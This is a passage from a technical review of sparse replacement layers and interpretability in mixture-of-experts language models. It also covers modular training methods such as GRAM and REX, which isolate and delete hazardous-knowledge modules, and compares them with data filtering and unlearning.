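| Pythia 410M | 28,658 | 32,768 | 67 million |
| Pythia 1.4B | 57,330 | 65,536 | 268 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86,015 | 98,304 | 604 million |

Each new layer has about eight times as many parameters as the one it replaces, so the conversion does not reduce the computing resources the model needs. The researchers trained the new layers to reproduce the original layers' output on 480 million tokens of web text, then put them into the model and measured its next-token loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next.

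The Mixture of Decoders raised the loss less than the transcoder did in all four models, at every number of active units tested. Its loss stayed similar as the number of active units fell. With the fewest active units, its reconstruction error (the squared difference from the original layer's output, relative to the size of that output) was up to ten times smaller than the transcoder's. It also did better than transcoders with an extra direct connection from input to output, even though these had more parameters.

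The researchers also had the models continue 512 short prompts and counted how many continuations stayed identical to the original model's. The Mixture of Decoders matched the original for longer than the alternatives did. Of the first eight continuations printed for Pythia 410M, it reproduced seven and the transcoder reproduced three. For GPT-2 small, it reproduced four and the transcoder reproduced none.

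To see whether the experts correspond to recognisable concepts, the researchers used 24 probing tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article or the language of a piece of code. Each probe predicts the label from the activation of a single expert. The best experts did about as well as the best transcoder features. On ten harder tasks about people's surnames, such as predicting the person's occupation, they did slightly worse.

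In a steering test, the researchers strongly amplified one expert at a time while the model continued the phrase "Let's talk about". Two other language models rated whether ten such continuations shared a theme and whether they were fluent. Across 100 experts, the results were similar to those for transcoders.

Matching transcoders on probing may not be a high standard. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that ordinary neurons do at least as well as transcoder features on 113 probing tasks in eight models. They also showed that probing results can mislead. Single neurons separated texts with and without particular two-word phrases almost perfectly, but the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the top text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, although some ways of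 training transcoders gave much lower figures.

### Few active units or a low error

A layer is easier to read when fewer units are active, but the error usually rises because each unit has to account for more of the output. The Mixture of Decoders achieves a lower error with the same number of units by making each unit more powerful, which also makes the units harder to read. A transcoder feature always adds the same vector, so a person can study it once, whereas an expert's output depends on the whole hidden vector $z$, which differs from token to token and which nobody has explained.

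For this reason, we can't compare the two designs by their number of active units. At the extreme, we could set $D$ and the hidden layer to the original weights and keep one expert permanently active with a list of ones. The replacement would then match the original layer exactly with one active unit, but we would have learned nothing about the layer.

The trained layers somewhat resemble this case. Oldfield and colleagues found that they tend to develop a shared expert that is active on every token and performs the computation common to them. A small change to the training largely prevents this while reducing accuracy only slightly, but all the experts still depend on the same unexplained $D^\top z$. Measuring the error with the shared expert alone would show how much the other experts contribute.

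### What reconstruction error misses

Reconstruction error weights every direction in the output equally, but a small error in one direction may affect later layers more than a large error in another. Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence of this when they kept only the few dozen most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction for the output. The result had a higher reconstruction error than transcoders but a lower KL divergence from the original model. The comparison somewhat favoured the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, but it still shows that a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a lower KL divergence.

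Broveak and colleagues also found that improving a measure within a layer did not reliably make the model more accurate. They retrained the routers of two converted models to prefer the experts with the largest estimated contribution to the layer's output. The chosen experts' share of this contribution rose from 88% to 96%, but accuracy rose by 1.0 point in one model and fell by 0.4 in the other.

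*DifFRACT* (2026) points out that small errors can accumulate from one layer to the next, so an error measured on one layer also does not show the effect of replacing every layer. The paper describes an image generator whose 32 MLP layers were all replaced by transcoders. The new images kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in small objects, textures and sharp edges.

### What next-token loss misses

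Next-token loss measures the effect on the whole model, but it compares the converted model with the text, not with the original model. Suppose the next word is "dog". The original gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 and "cat" 0.5, while the converted model gives "dog" 0.4 and "horse" 0.5. Both have a loss of 0.92 on this word, although their most likely words differ. KL divergence and the test with identical continuations would both detect the difference.

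None of these measures shows whether the new layer computes its output in the same way as the old one. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this for transcoders by comparing the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two tables, which is 1 if they match up to scale and about 0 if they are unrelated, was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely copied single neurons of the original layer. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

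The remaining features also depended more on chance. Two transcoders with about a million features each, trained identically except for their random starting weights, shared only about 22,000 features. About half of these were near-copies of neurons.

The Jacobian test measures only how the layers respond to very small changes in the input. It would still be a useful check on the Mixture of Decoders, whose low error on ordinary text does not show whether it responds to changes in the same way as the layer it replaces.

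## Experts that can be used without the rest of the model

Dividing a dense layer into experts saves computation but not memory. To save memory too, a model would have to use the same few experts for a whole subject. Wang and colleagues trained EMO to do this.

### Why an ordinary mixture of experts resists cutting

The experts in an ordinary MoE often specialise in low-level patterns, so an engineer who kept only the experts for medical terms would delete the ones that process "of" and "the".

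The usual training method spreads subjects out further. Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts while the others learn little. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is that expert's average routing probability. Developers often compute the penalty over a few documents at a time. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that if all of these documents are about medicine, the penalty pushes medical tokens towards every expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show in a simplified setting that the penalty makes the router ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. If a batch is about one subject, the router could therefore ignore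 that subject.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined three MoEs on exam questions from nine fields and found that a small group of experts, a "standing committee", received most of the routing weight in every field. Selecting experts by routing weight would then mostly select this committee and leave little room for experts specialized in the subject. However, the researchers normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions often end with the same words, which could exaggerate the overlap between fields.

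### Methods that need labelled subjects

Developers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what each expert is for. BTX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025) divide the training data into labelled domains such as mathematics and biomedicine, train separate experts on them, and merge the results into one MoE. Ai2's *Train separately, merge together* describes a similar method for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text. This method lets developers upgrade one expert without affecting the others.

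Labels are hard to obtain for a whole training set, and many texts fit more than one. A fixed list of domains also makes the model harder to use for subjects not on the list. ModuleFormer, an earlier attempt to avoid labels, rewards a strong statistical link between tokens and experts. When Wang and colleagues reproduced it, it did no better than an ordinary MoE, and its performance dropped sharply with fewer than 40% of its experts.

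### One pool of experts per document

EMO needs to know only where each document begins and ends. Most documents stay on one subject, so during training the model makes all tokens in a document share a pool of experts:

1. The router computes its usual probabilities $p_t$ for every token $t$.
2. It averages them over the document's $T$ tokens. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the pool:

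$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

3. For each token, it sets the probabilities outside the pool to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1:

$$\hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in \mathcal{D}$$

4. Each token uses the $k$ experts in the pool with the highest rescaled probabilities.

Suppose a document has three tokens, the layer has four experts, $k$ is 1 and $d$ is 2:

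| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Ordinary choice | EMO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 4 | 2 |
| kidney | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| filters | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.27 | | |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The word "the" would normally go to expert 4, but its probabilities rescaled over the pool are 0.33 for expert 1 and 0.67 for expert 2, so it goes to expert 2. Over many medical documents, experts 1 and 2 learn to process the ordinary words in medical text as well as the technical ones, so they no longer depend on expert 4.

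The pool size $d$ is chosen at random for each document, from $k$ to the full number of experts. In a shorter training run with $d$ fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6 on the MMLU exam questions with 32 experts and 33.6 with all 128. With random pool sizes, it scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all 128.

The pools conflict with a balancing penalty computed over only a few documents. Suppose each token uses one of four experts, and two documents of equal length are processed. The medical document divides its tokens equally between experts 1 and 2, and the legal document does the same with experts 3 and 4. If the average routing probabilities equal these shares, the penalty for the medical document alone is 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2. Over both documents together, every expert has a share of 0.25, and the penalty is 1, the ideal value for perfectly even use. Wang and colleagues therefore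 count expert use across all the documents that their processors handle in parallel. Training was unstable with the usual penalty, which covers only a few documents at a time.

### The cost to the full model

Each layer of EMO has 127 experts that the router can choose from and one shared expert. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, and trained an ordinary MoE with the same architecture on the same data. They also trained shorter versions on 130 billion tokens, including a dense model with the same number of active parameters:

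| Model | Training tokens | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five generation tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MoE | 1 trillion | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 1 trillion | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary MoE | 130 billion | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO | 130 billion | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |
| Dense | 130 billion | 54.1 | 41.5 | 33.0 | 12.2 | 2.7 |

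MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. EMO is slightly behind the ordinary MoE on the same four of the five measures after both lengths of training, so the pools probably make the model slightly worse, although Wang and colleagues conclude that EMO matches the ordinary MoE.

### Keeping an eighth of the experts

To shrink the model for use on one subject, the researchers ran it on a few example questions, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, and deleted all but the highest-ranked. EMO lost an average of about 1 point across the subjects in MMLU and MMLU-Pro when it kept 25% of its experts, and 3 points when it kept 12.5%. The ordinary MoE lost about 10 and 15 points. On MMLU, a loss of 15 points would leave it with 27, barely above the 25 expected from guessing.

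The researchers also tried adding the pools late. They took an ordinary MoE after its trillion tokens and used the pools only in a final phase of 50 billion. These are its MMLU scores next to EMO's:

| Experts kept | EMO | Pools added late |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 16 experts, the late version lost about 7 points, less than half as much as the ordinary MoE. Developers might therefore be able to make an existing MoE separable with about 5% more training. Changing the balancing alone is probably not enough, because the ordinary MoE appears to have used the same global balancing as EMO.

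One GSM8K problem says that Harry slept 9 hours and James slept two thirds as long, and asks for the difference. With eight experts, EMO correctly answered 3, while the ordinary MoE repeated "2005" over and over. With 32 experts, the ordinary MoE wrote a fluent sentence but wrongly answered 7. EMO also made mistakes when reduced to eight experts. Asked for the yearly cost of four \$15 car washes a month, it gave the monthly cost, though it answered correctly with 32 experts.

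Anyone with limited memory could instead train a smaller model from the start. In the shorter training runs, 32 experts taken from EMO did at least as well as an MoE trained with only 32, and eight did at least as well as the dense model. The models trained at the smaller size did better only in the "other" category of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which mixes unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages because of that mix. That is reasonable, but the memory savings still depend on knowing what users will ask about.

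The researchers reported only scores, which do not show how often the cut-down model and the full one gave the same answers. They also suggest switching off experts for unwanted topics, such as gambling in an application for children. Keeping a subject's most-used experts does not test whether this would remove the knowledge, because the remaining experts may still hold some of what the model knew about other subjects. Developers who want to remove knowledge can train experts so that they can be deleted.

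### Word types or small tasks?

Wang and colleagues also compared what the two models' experts had learned. They recorded the routing probabilities of the first 100 tokens in each of 12,000 documents, sorted the tokens into 32 clusters with similar routing, and had a language model describe each cluster. The ordinary MoE's clusters included "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles", while EMO's included "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections".

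In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) reached a different conclusion about ordinary MoEs by studying one expert at a time. For each expert, they found the 20 texts in which it added the largest vector to the model's running total. They gave a language model these texts and the next tokens that the expert made more likely, and asked it for a one-sentence label. A second language model then used the label to distinguish texts that activated the expert from texts that activated others. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a label identifies most of the right texts and few wrong ones.

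Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform small, specific tasks. One closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another completes the names of Iranian provinces and counties. The researchers then wrote new sentences to fit the labels of 30 experts. For an expert that completes common phrases, they might use "the elephant in the room" and measure how much the expert raises the score of "room". In most cases, the expert a sentence was written for was among the eight largest contributors in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select that expert 80% of the time.

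Another of their tests is less convincing. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 categories and measured how far the tokens that each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. The difference was greatest with 5,000 categories, which they interpret as a sign that the experts perform narrow tasks. But subdividing categories never lowers this kind of measure, so even an expert in one broad subject could score higher with finer categories.

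The two findings are mostly compatible. Closing a bracket is both a small task and a low-level pattern, and Herbst and colleagues' categories include grammar and word endings. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by their routing across many experts, which shows what those tokens have in common, while labels for single experts can be narrower. On either account, a subject such as medicine needs many experts, and most of them are also used for other subjects.

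Researchers disagree more sharply about whether one sentence can describe an expert. Lasy and colleagues used a network similar to a transcoder to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 topics. In two models, an expert's 20 features covered about 11 topics on average, compared with 1 for an expert in a single topic and about 17 for randomly chosen features. They conclude that each expert handles a collection of largely unrelated small topics. Grouping unrelated topics may benefit the network, since they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere with each other.

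This does not rule out some broader specialisation, because a subject like medicine could span several of the 50 topics. The methods also differ, because Herbst and colleagues label each expert using the texts where it contributes most, which may reveal its main function and miss the others.

### Subject knowledge inside mixed experts

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for subject specialisation in neurons instead of whole experts. In six ordinary MoEs, they scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and selected the top 6.25% for each type of text. Two samples of the same type, such as medicine or code, shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different types shared 15–24%. Two random selections would share about 6%.

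Ordinary MoEs organise their neurons partly by subject, but the neurons for one subject are in experts that are also used for other subjects. Not all of the difference comes from the subject, though. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form text of the same type, the overlap was only 35%.

They then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores across all types of text. With 75% of the neurons left, the models kept 91–98% of their average performance. This method makes an ordinary MoE smaller without limiting it to one subject.

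None of this shows what happens when someone deletes the experts that a subject seems to use. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this on Command A+, an ordinary MoE with 218 billion parameters. They chose 16 experts for each of three languages and three skills, and fixed their choices and predictions before deleting anything. They counted a group as a module if deleting it did more damage than deleting random experts, and at least three times as much damage to its own subject as to any related one.

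Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Deleting it raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Deleting the Spanish group damaged Arabic about a third as much as Spanish, which is right at the limit. Deleting the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but the mathematics test had only 25 questions. The mathematics group looked more separable when the researchers measured the probability of correct solutions instead of accuracy.

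Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, so a router can recognise it from single tokens. Mathematics and general reasoning probably share much of their computation. Running the same test on EMO would show whether its pools separate skills as well as topics.

### Sparse routing and readable neurons

The neurons in an ordinary MoE's experts may be easier to interpret than those of a dense model, even if the experts cannot work alone. Herbst and colleagues tested this on 12 models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained probes on the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. In MoEs, a single neuron was often nearly enough to detect the concept. Dense models usually needed more neurons, including one with seven times as many active parameters as the MoE from the same family.

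However, the comparison favours the MoEs. The researchers took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives an MoE with 64 experts per layer 64 times as many attempts as a dense model of the same depth. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly separated examples of the concept from other tokens. If 95% of an expert's tokens were examples of the concept, a probe that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of 0.97.

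Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied the question in toy models where they knew every concept in advance. The models had to compress 100 numbers, most of them zero, and then restore them. A dense model with 20 hidden dimensions packed several numbers into each dimension. This is called superposition, and it makes neurons hard to interpret. When the researchers divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, superposition decreased as the number of experts increased.

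The dense model restored the numbers more accurately than the MoEs at every level of sparsity. It also used all 20 dimensions on each input, while the MoEs used only four or five, so the difference may not come from superposition alone. The toy models had no attention and did not process language, and the researchers do not know whether the result holds for large transformers.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed a language model, MoE-X, to have few active neurons. It uses ReLU neurons and a router that prefers the experts likely to activate the fewest. The router estimates this number without running the experts. If an expert has $D$ neurons, and their inputs for a token follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected number of active neurons is

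$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a value. The router computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the token's vector and averages of the expert's weights.

The researchers trained small models on written records of chess games, because the position on the board provides a known set of concepts to look for. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position:

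| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE with the new router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| MoE with ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All the models predicted moves about equally well. Most of the improvement came from using an MoE and ReLU neurons. When combined with ReLU, the new router added only about 0.01 to each score. ReLU made the dense model's neurons less readable, so sparser activations do not always help. The MoEs had four times as many neurons in each layer as the dense models, although they used the same number per token. In Yang and colleagues' earlier tests, widening a dense layer made its neurons more readable, so some of the MoEs' advantage may come from their width.

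On ordinary text, a small version of MoE-X predicted words better than GPT-2 small (perplexity 19.4 against 22.8) but slightly worse than an ordinary MoE (18.4). Language models could describe its neurons about as accurately as they could describe features extracted from GPT-2 with a separate network. The larger version did better still, but it has only 555 million active parameters. Yang and colleagues did not test whether any of the experts could work without the others.

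## Hazardous knowledge placed in removable modules

Removing a module of hazardous knowledge works only if the remaining parameters don't also contain that knowledge, a requirement that doesn't apply when shrinking EMO for one subject. Much of this knowledge is dual-use. Virology can help a researcher develop a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen. A developer might therefore want to keep a model's virology module for a vetted laboratory and remove it for everyone else.

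### Filtering and unlearning

Data filtering removes hazardous text from the training data before training begins. The model never learns from that text, so researchers treat filtering as the standard for other methods to match. But the developer has to find the text first, and must train a separate model for each combination of subjects to be removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it removes over 8% of the training data.

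Unlearning changes a model after training. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps those for other text close to their original values. This takes little compute, but the knowledge can return with further training. Shilov and colleagues measured this on models with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, from which they had removed biology knowledge in different ways. To predict biology text as well as a model with nothing removed, the RMU model had to be trained on 13 million more tokens of biology text, compared with 85 to 92 million for models whose training data had been filtered.

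### Gradient routing

After each batch of text, training computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. These numbers form the gradient, and an ordinary update moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, restricts which parameters can learn from which text. In a simple form, the change to parameter $\theta_j$ after text $z$ is

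$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\, m_j(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $m_j(z)$ is 1 if the parameter can be updated on this text and 0 if not. A parameter that can't be updated on a text can still help predict it.

Narrow labels can capture a broader subject. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model in which training on the word "California" could update only the weights that write to one particular entry of each token's vector. That entry also became associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed, an effect they call absorption. A plausible explanation is that once part of a network specialises in a subject, training on similar text mostly changes that part, even without routing.

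Shilov and colleagues reserved some attention heads and MLP neurons for biology, let labelled biology text update only those, and deleted them after training. The model then needed 92 million tokens to recover its biology knowledge, as many as a model trained on data from which a strict filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. But it learned general knowledge about 6% more slowly.

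### One module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects with a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They train a dense transformer from scratch and add small MLPs to each layer, one for every subject they may want to remove. With $h$ for the layer's input, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h), \qquad m_1 = 1$$

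$E_1$ is the large core MLP, which always runs. The other $E_i$ are the auxiliary modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. GRAM has no router. During training the label on the text determines which modules run, and afterwards the developer chooses them.

| Text in the batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, and sometimes one random module | Everything that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core sometimes |
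| Unlabelled | The core and every module | Everything |

The "core" here includes all the shared parameters, such as attention. Two probabilities control the word "sometimes". Let $p_{\text{cr}}$ be the chance that a random module joins in on general text. If it is zero, the modules never process general text and interfere with it when switched on. In a small model trained on children's stories, the score on general text was then 0.98 with every module deleted and 0.87 with one active. If it is 1, the core comes to depend on the modules, and the score without them fell to 0.79. (These scores are compute ratios, explained below, on which 1 matches an ordinary model.)

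The other probability, $p_{\text{as}}$, is the chance that the core also learns from a virology batch. A low value isolates the subject better, but the core misses some useful text. Roland and colleagues used 0.5 in their main experiment, so the core learned from about half of the hazardous batches. Some knowledge of the subject must therefore remain after deletion, and how much has to be measured experimentally.

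### Reading a compute ratio

Losses on different subjects are hard to compare, since some text is easier to predict. Roland and colleagues convert each loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and fit a curve to its loss on each subject after $s$ steps:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Reading the curve backwards gives the step at which the baseline reached any given loss. The compute ratio of a model $M$ with loss $\ell_M$ is

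$$\mathrm{CR}(M) = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_M)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, reaching a loss on virology of 2.10 at step 6,000 and 2.00 at the end. If another model has a loss of 2.10 after its virology module is deleted, its compute ratio is 0.6, meaning that it predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training. In this example, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.6 when the loss is only 5% higher, because late training lowers the loss slowly.

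A model that has never trained on a subject does not score zero, since general text teaches much of the language that the subject uses. These are average ratios for the model trained on children's stories, where the removable subjects were topics such as alien encounters:

| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
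| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The recovery test trains each model briefly on a small sample of the removed topic and measures its loss again. GRAM's loss matches that of filtering both before and after this training, while MaxEnt's loss returns almost to the baseline after it.

Given a story opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside, GRAM with the alien module wrote about a small glowing alien in the yard. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. A model trained without alien stories also wrote about a robot.

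### Four subjects in an 800-million-parameter model

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the specialist ones, so that a module could not score well just by learning the format.

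The researchers compared five versions of the GRAM model, one with no modules and four with a single module each, with five models trained on filtered data. On average, the two methods performed similarly on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed, but filtering took five training runs instead of one. After the recovery test, which used about 1.3% as much text on the subject as the model had originally seen, GRAM again resembled filtering, while most of the knowledge MaxEnt had removed returned.

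A simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. GRAM did better when several modules were on together. Its virology score stayed the same with all four on, although no training batch in this experiment had used that combination. Adding the adapters together made every subject worse. One GRAM model with four modules therefore offers 16 working combinations. GRAM built from adapters performed much like GRAM built from MLPs, so the shape of the module matters little.

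### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the training data in proportion and keeping the four subjects at 1% of the general text. They removed every subject except virology and compared GRAM with one filtered model at each size. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, probably because small models mostly learn general language from specialist text, while larger ones learn more of the subject.

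Roland and colleagues point out that the ratio is relative to a baseline that also improves, and in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the removed subjects. The recovery test also gets easier to pass as models grow, because it always uses about half a million tokens per subject. That is over a fifth of what the smallest model saw on that subject, but only about 0.2% of what the largest saw. So some of the growing resistance comes from the design of the test.

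The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it kept. In the smaller models, a flaw in how the software added up gradients had weakened the modules, so the researchers compensated by showing the models the specialist text three or four times as often. They fixed the flaw for the 5-billion-parameter model but kept the extra text. This explains the outlier reasonably well, though they did not rerun the model to confirm it.

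Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary and says that no Claude model uses GRAM. A developer would have to build GRAM in before training starts, so it can't be added to existing models.

### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from a trained mixture of experts, whose hazardous knowledge is already spread over many experts. Their method, REX, adds new experts to hold that knowledge and later deletes them:

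1. **Copy.** In each layer, count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. Copy the eight experts with the largest difference, together with their rows in the router. Then scale down the originals, to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their strength.
2. **Restrict learning.** Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text may update only the new experts, and general text only the original ones. Both update the router, and the other shared parameters stay frozen. On general text, the new experts cannot run at all.
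3. **Steer the router.** Add penalties that send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
4. **Delete and clean up.** Remove the new experts, then apply a light version of RMU to some of the experts that remain.

Subtracting the two frequencies in step 1 keeps REX from copying a "standing committee" of general-purpose experts.

The steering in step 3 has two parts. On hazardous text, let $z$ be the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts. The penalty is proportional to

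$$\max(0,\ \tau - z)$$

where the target $\tau$ is 0.75 for two of the models and 0.65 for the third. A share of 0.60 misses a target of 0.75 by 0.15. A similar penalty applies on general text if the share exceeds 0.02.

But even an expert with a tiny share still runs. On general text, Jin and colleagues therefore also compare the highest score among the new experts, $h_{\max}$, with the lowest score that would earn an original expert a place, $s_K$:

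$$\max(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max}))$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, $s_K = 1.20$ and $h_{\max} = 1.15$, the penalty is 0.05. The new expert would not have run, but its score was only 0.05 below $s_K$, less than the required margin $\delta$.

Training raised the new experts' share on hazardous biology text from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity, which had much less training text, the share reached only 35–47%.

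"Moving" only loosely describes what happens to the knowledge. In four of the six experiments, including both with Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so those experts kept what they had copied while training changed the original experts and the router.

### Three models with and without the new experts

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4. The first two have 256 experts per layer and Gemma has 128, and all three run eight of them on each token. The hazard score is accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological and cyber threats, where guessing scores 25%. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU. "With" and "without" refer to the new experts, after the cleanup:

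| Model and subject | Hazard: original | With | Without | MMLU: original | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
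| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 71.9 |

On Qwen3.5, deleting the biology experts lowers the hazard score by 48.4 points and MMLU by 2.9. Compared with the original model, MMLU falls by 5.2 points, because the earlier steps also lower it. Accuracy fell most on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, from 86.9% to 66.9%, compared with a drop from 81.7% to 79.0% on the rest.

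The separation is weakest for cybersecurity on Gemma, where deletion lowered scores by 9.5 points on both the hazard questions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most of the mathematics gap closed after further training.

### What the final unlearning step contributes

Deletion alone leaves a lot behind. These are the biology hazard scores with each step applied separately:

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
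|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Cleanup of the original model, no new experts | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deletion and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

Before the cleanup, deleting the new experts lowered the score by only 18.9 points, because much of the knowledge was still in the original experts, or in the attention layers and other parameters that REX does not train. By this measure, the cleanup does more than the deletion. The 48.4 points measure how much the new experts add to a model in which RMU has already suppressed the other copies of the knowledge.

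The new experts do hold something specific, however. When Jin and colleagues deleted them from Intern-S2, the score fell from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting eight random original experts per layer instead lowered it only to 78.9%, averaged over five random choices.

Whether the steering moves knowledge into the new experts is less clear. With only the restriction on learning from hazardous text, Intern-S2 scored 84.2% with the new experts and 68.4% without them. With the full method, it scored 79.4% and 64.3%. The additional steps lowered both scores by similar amounts and did not widen the gap between them, so they seem to have removed a little knowledge from the whole model.

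### Training before or after deletion

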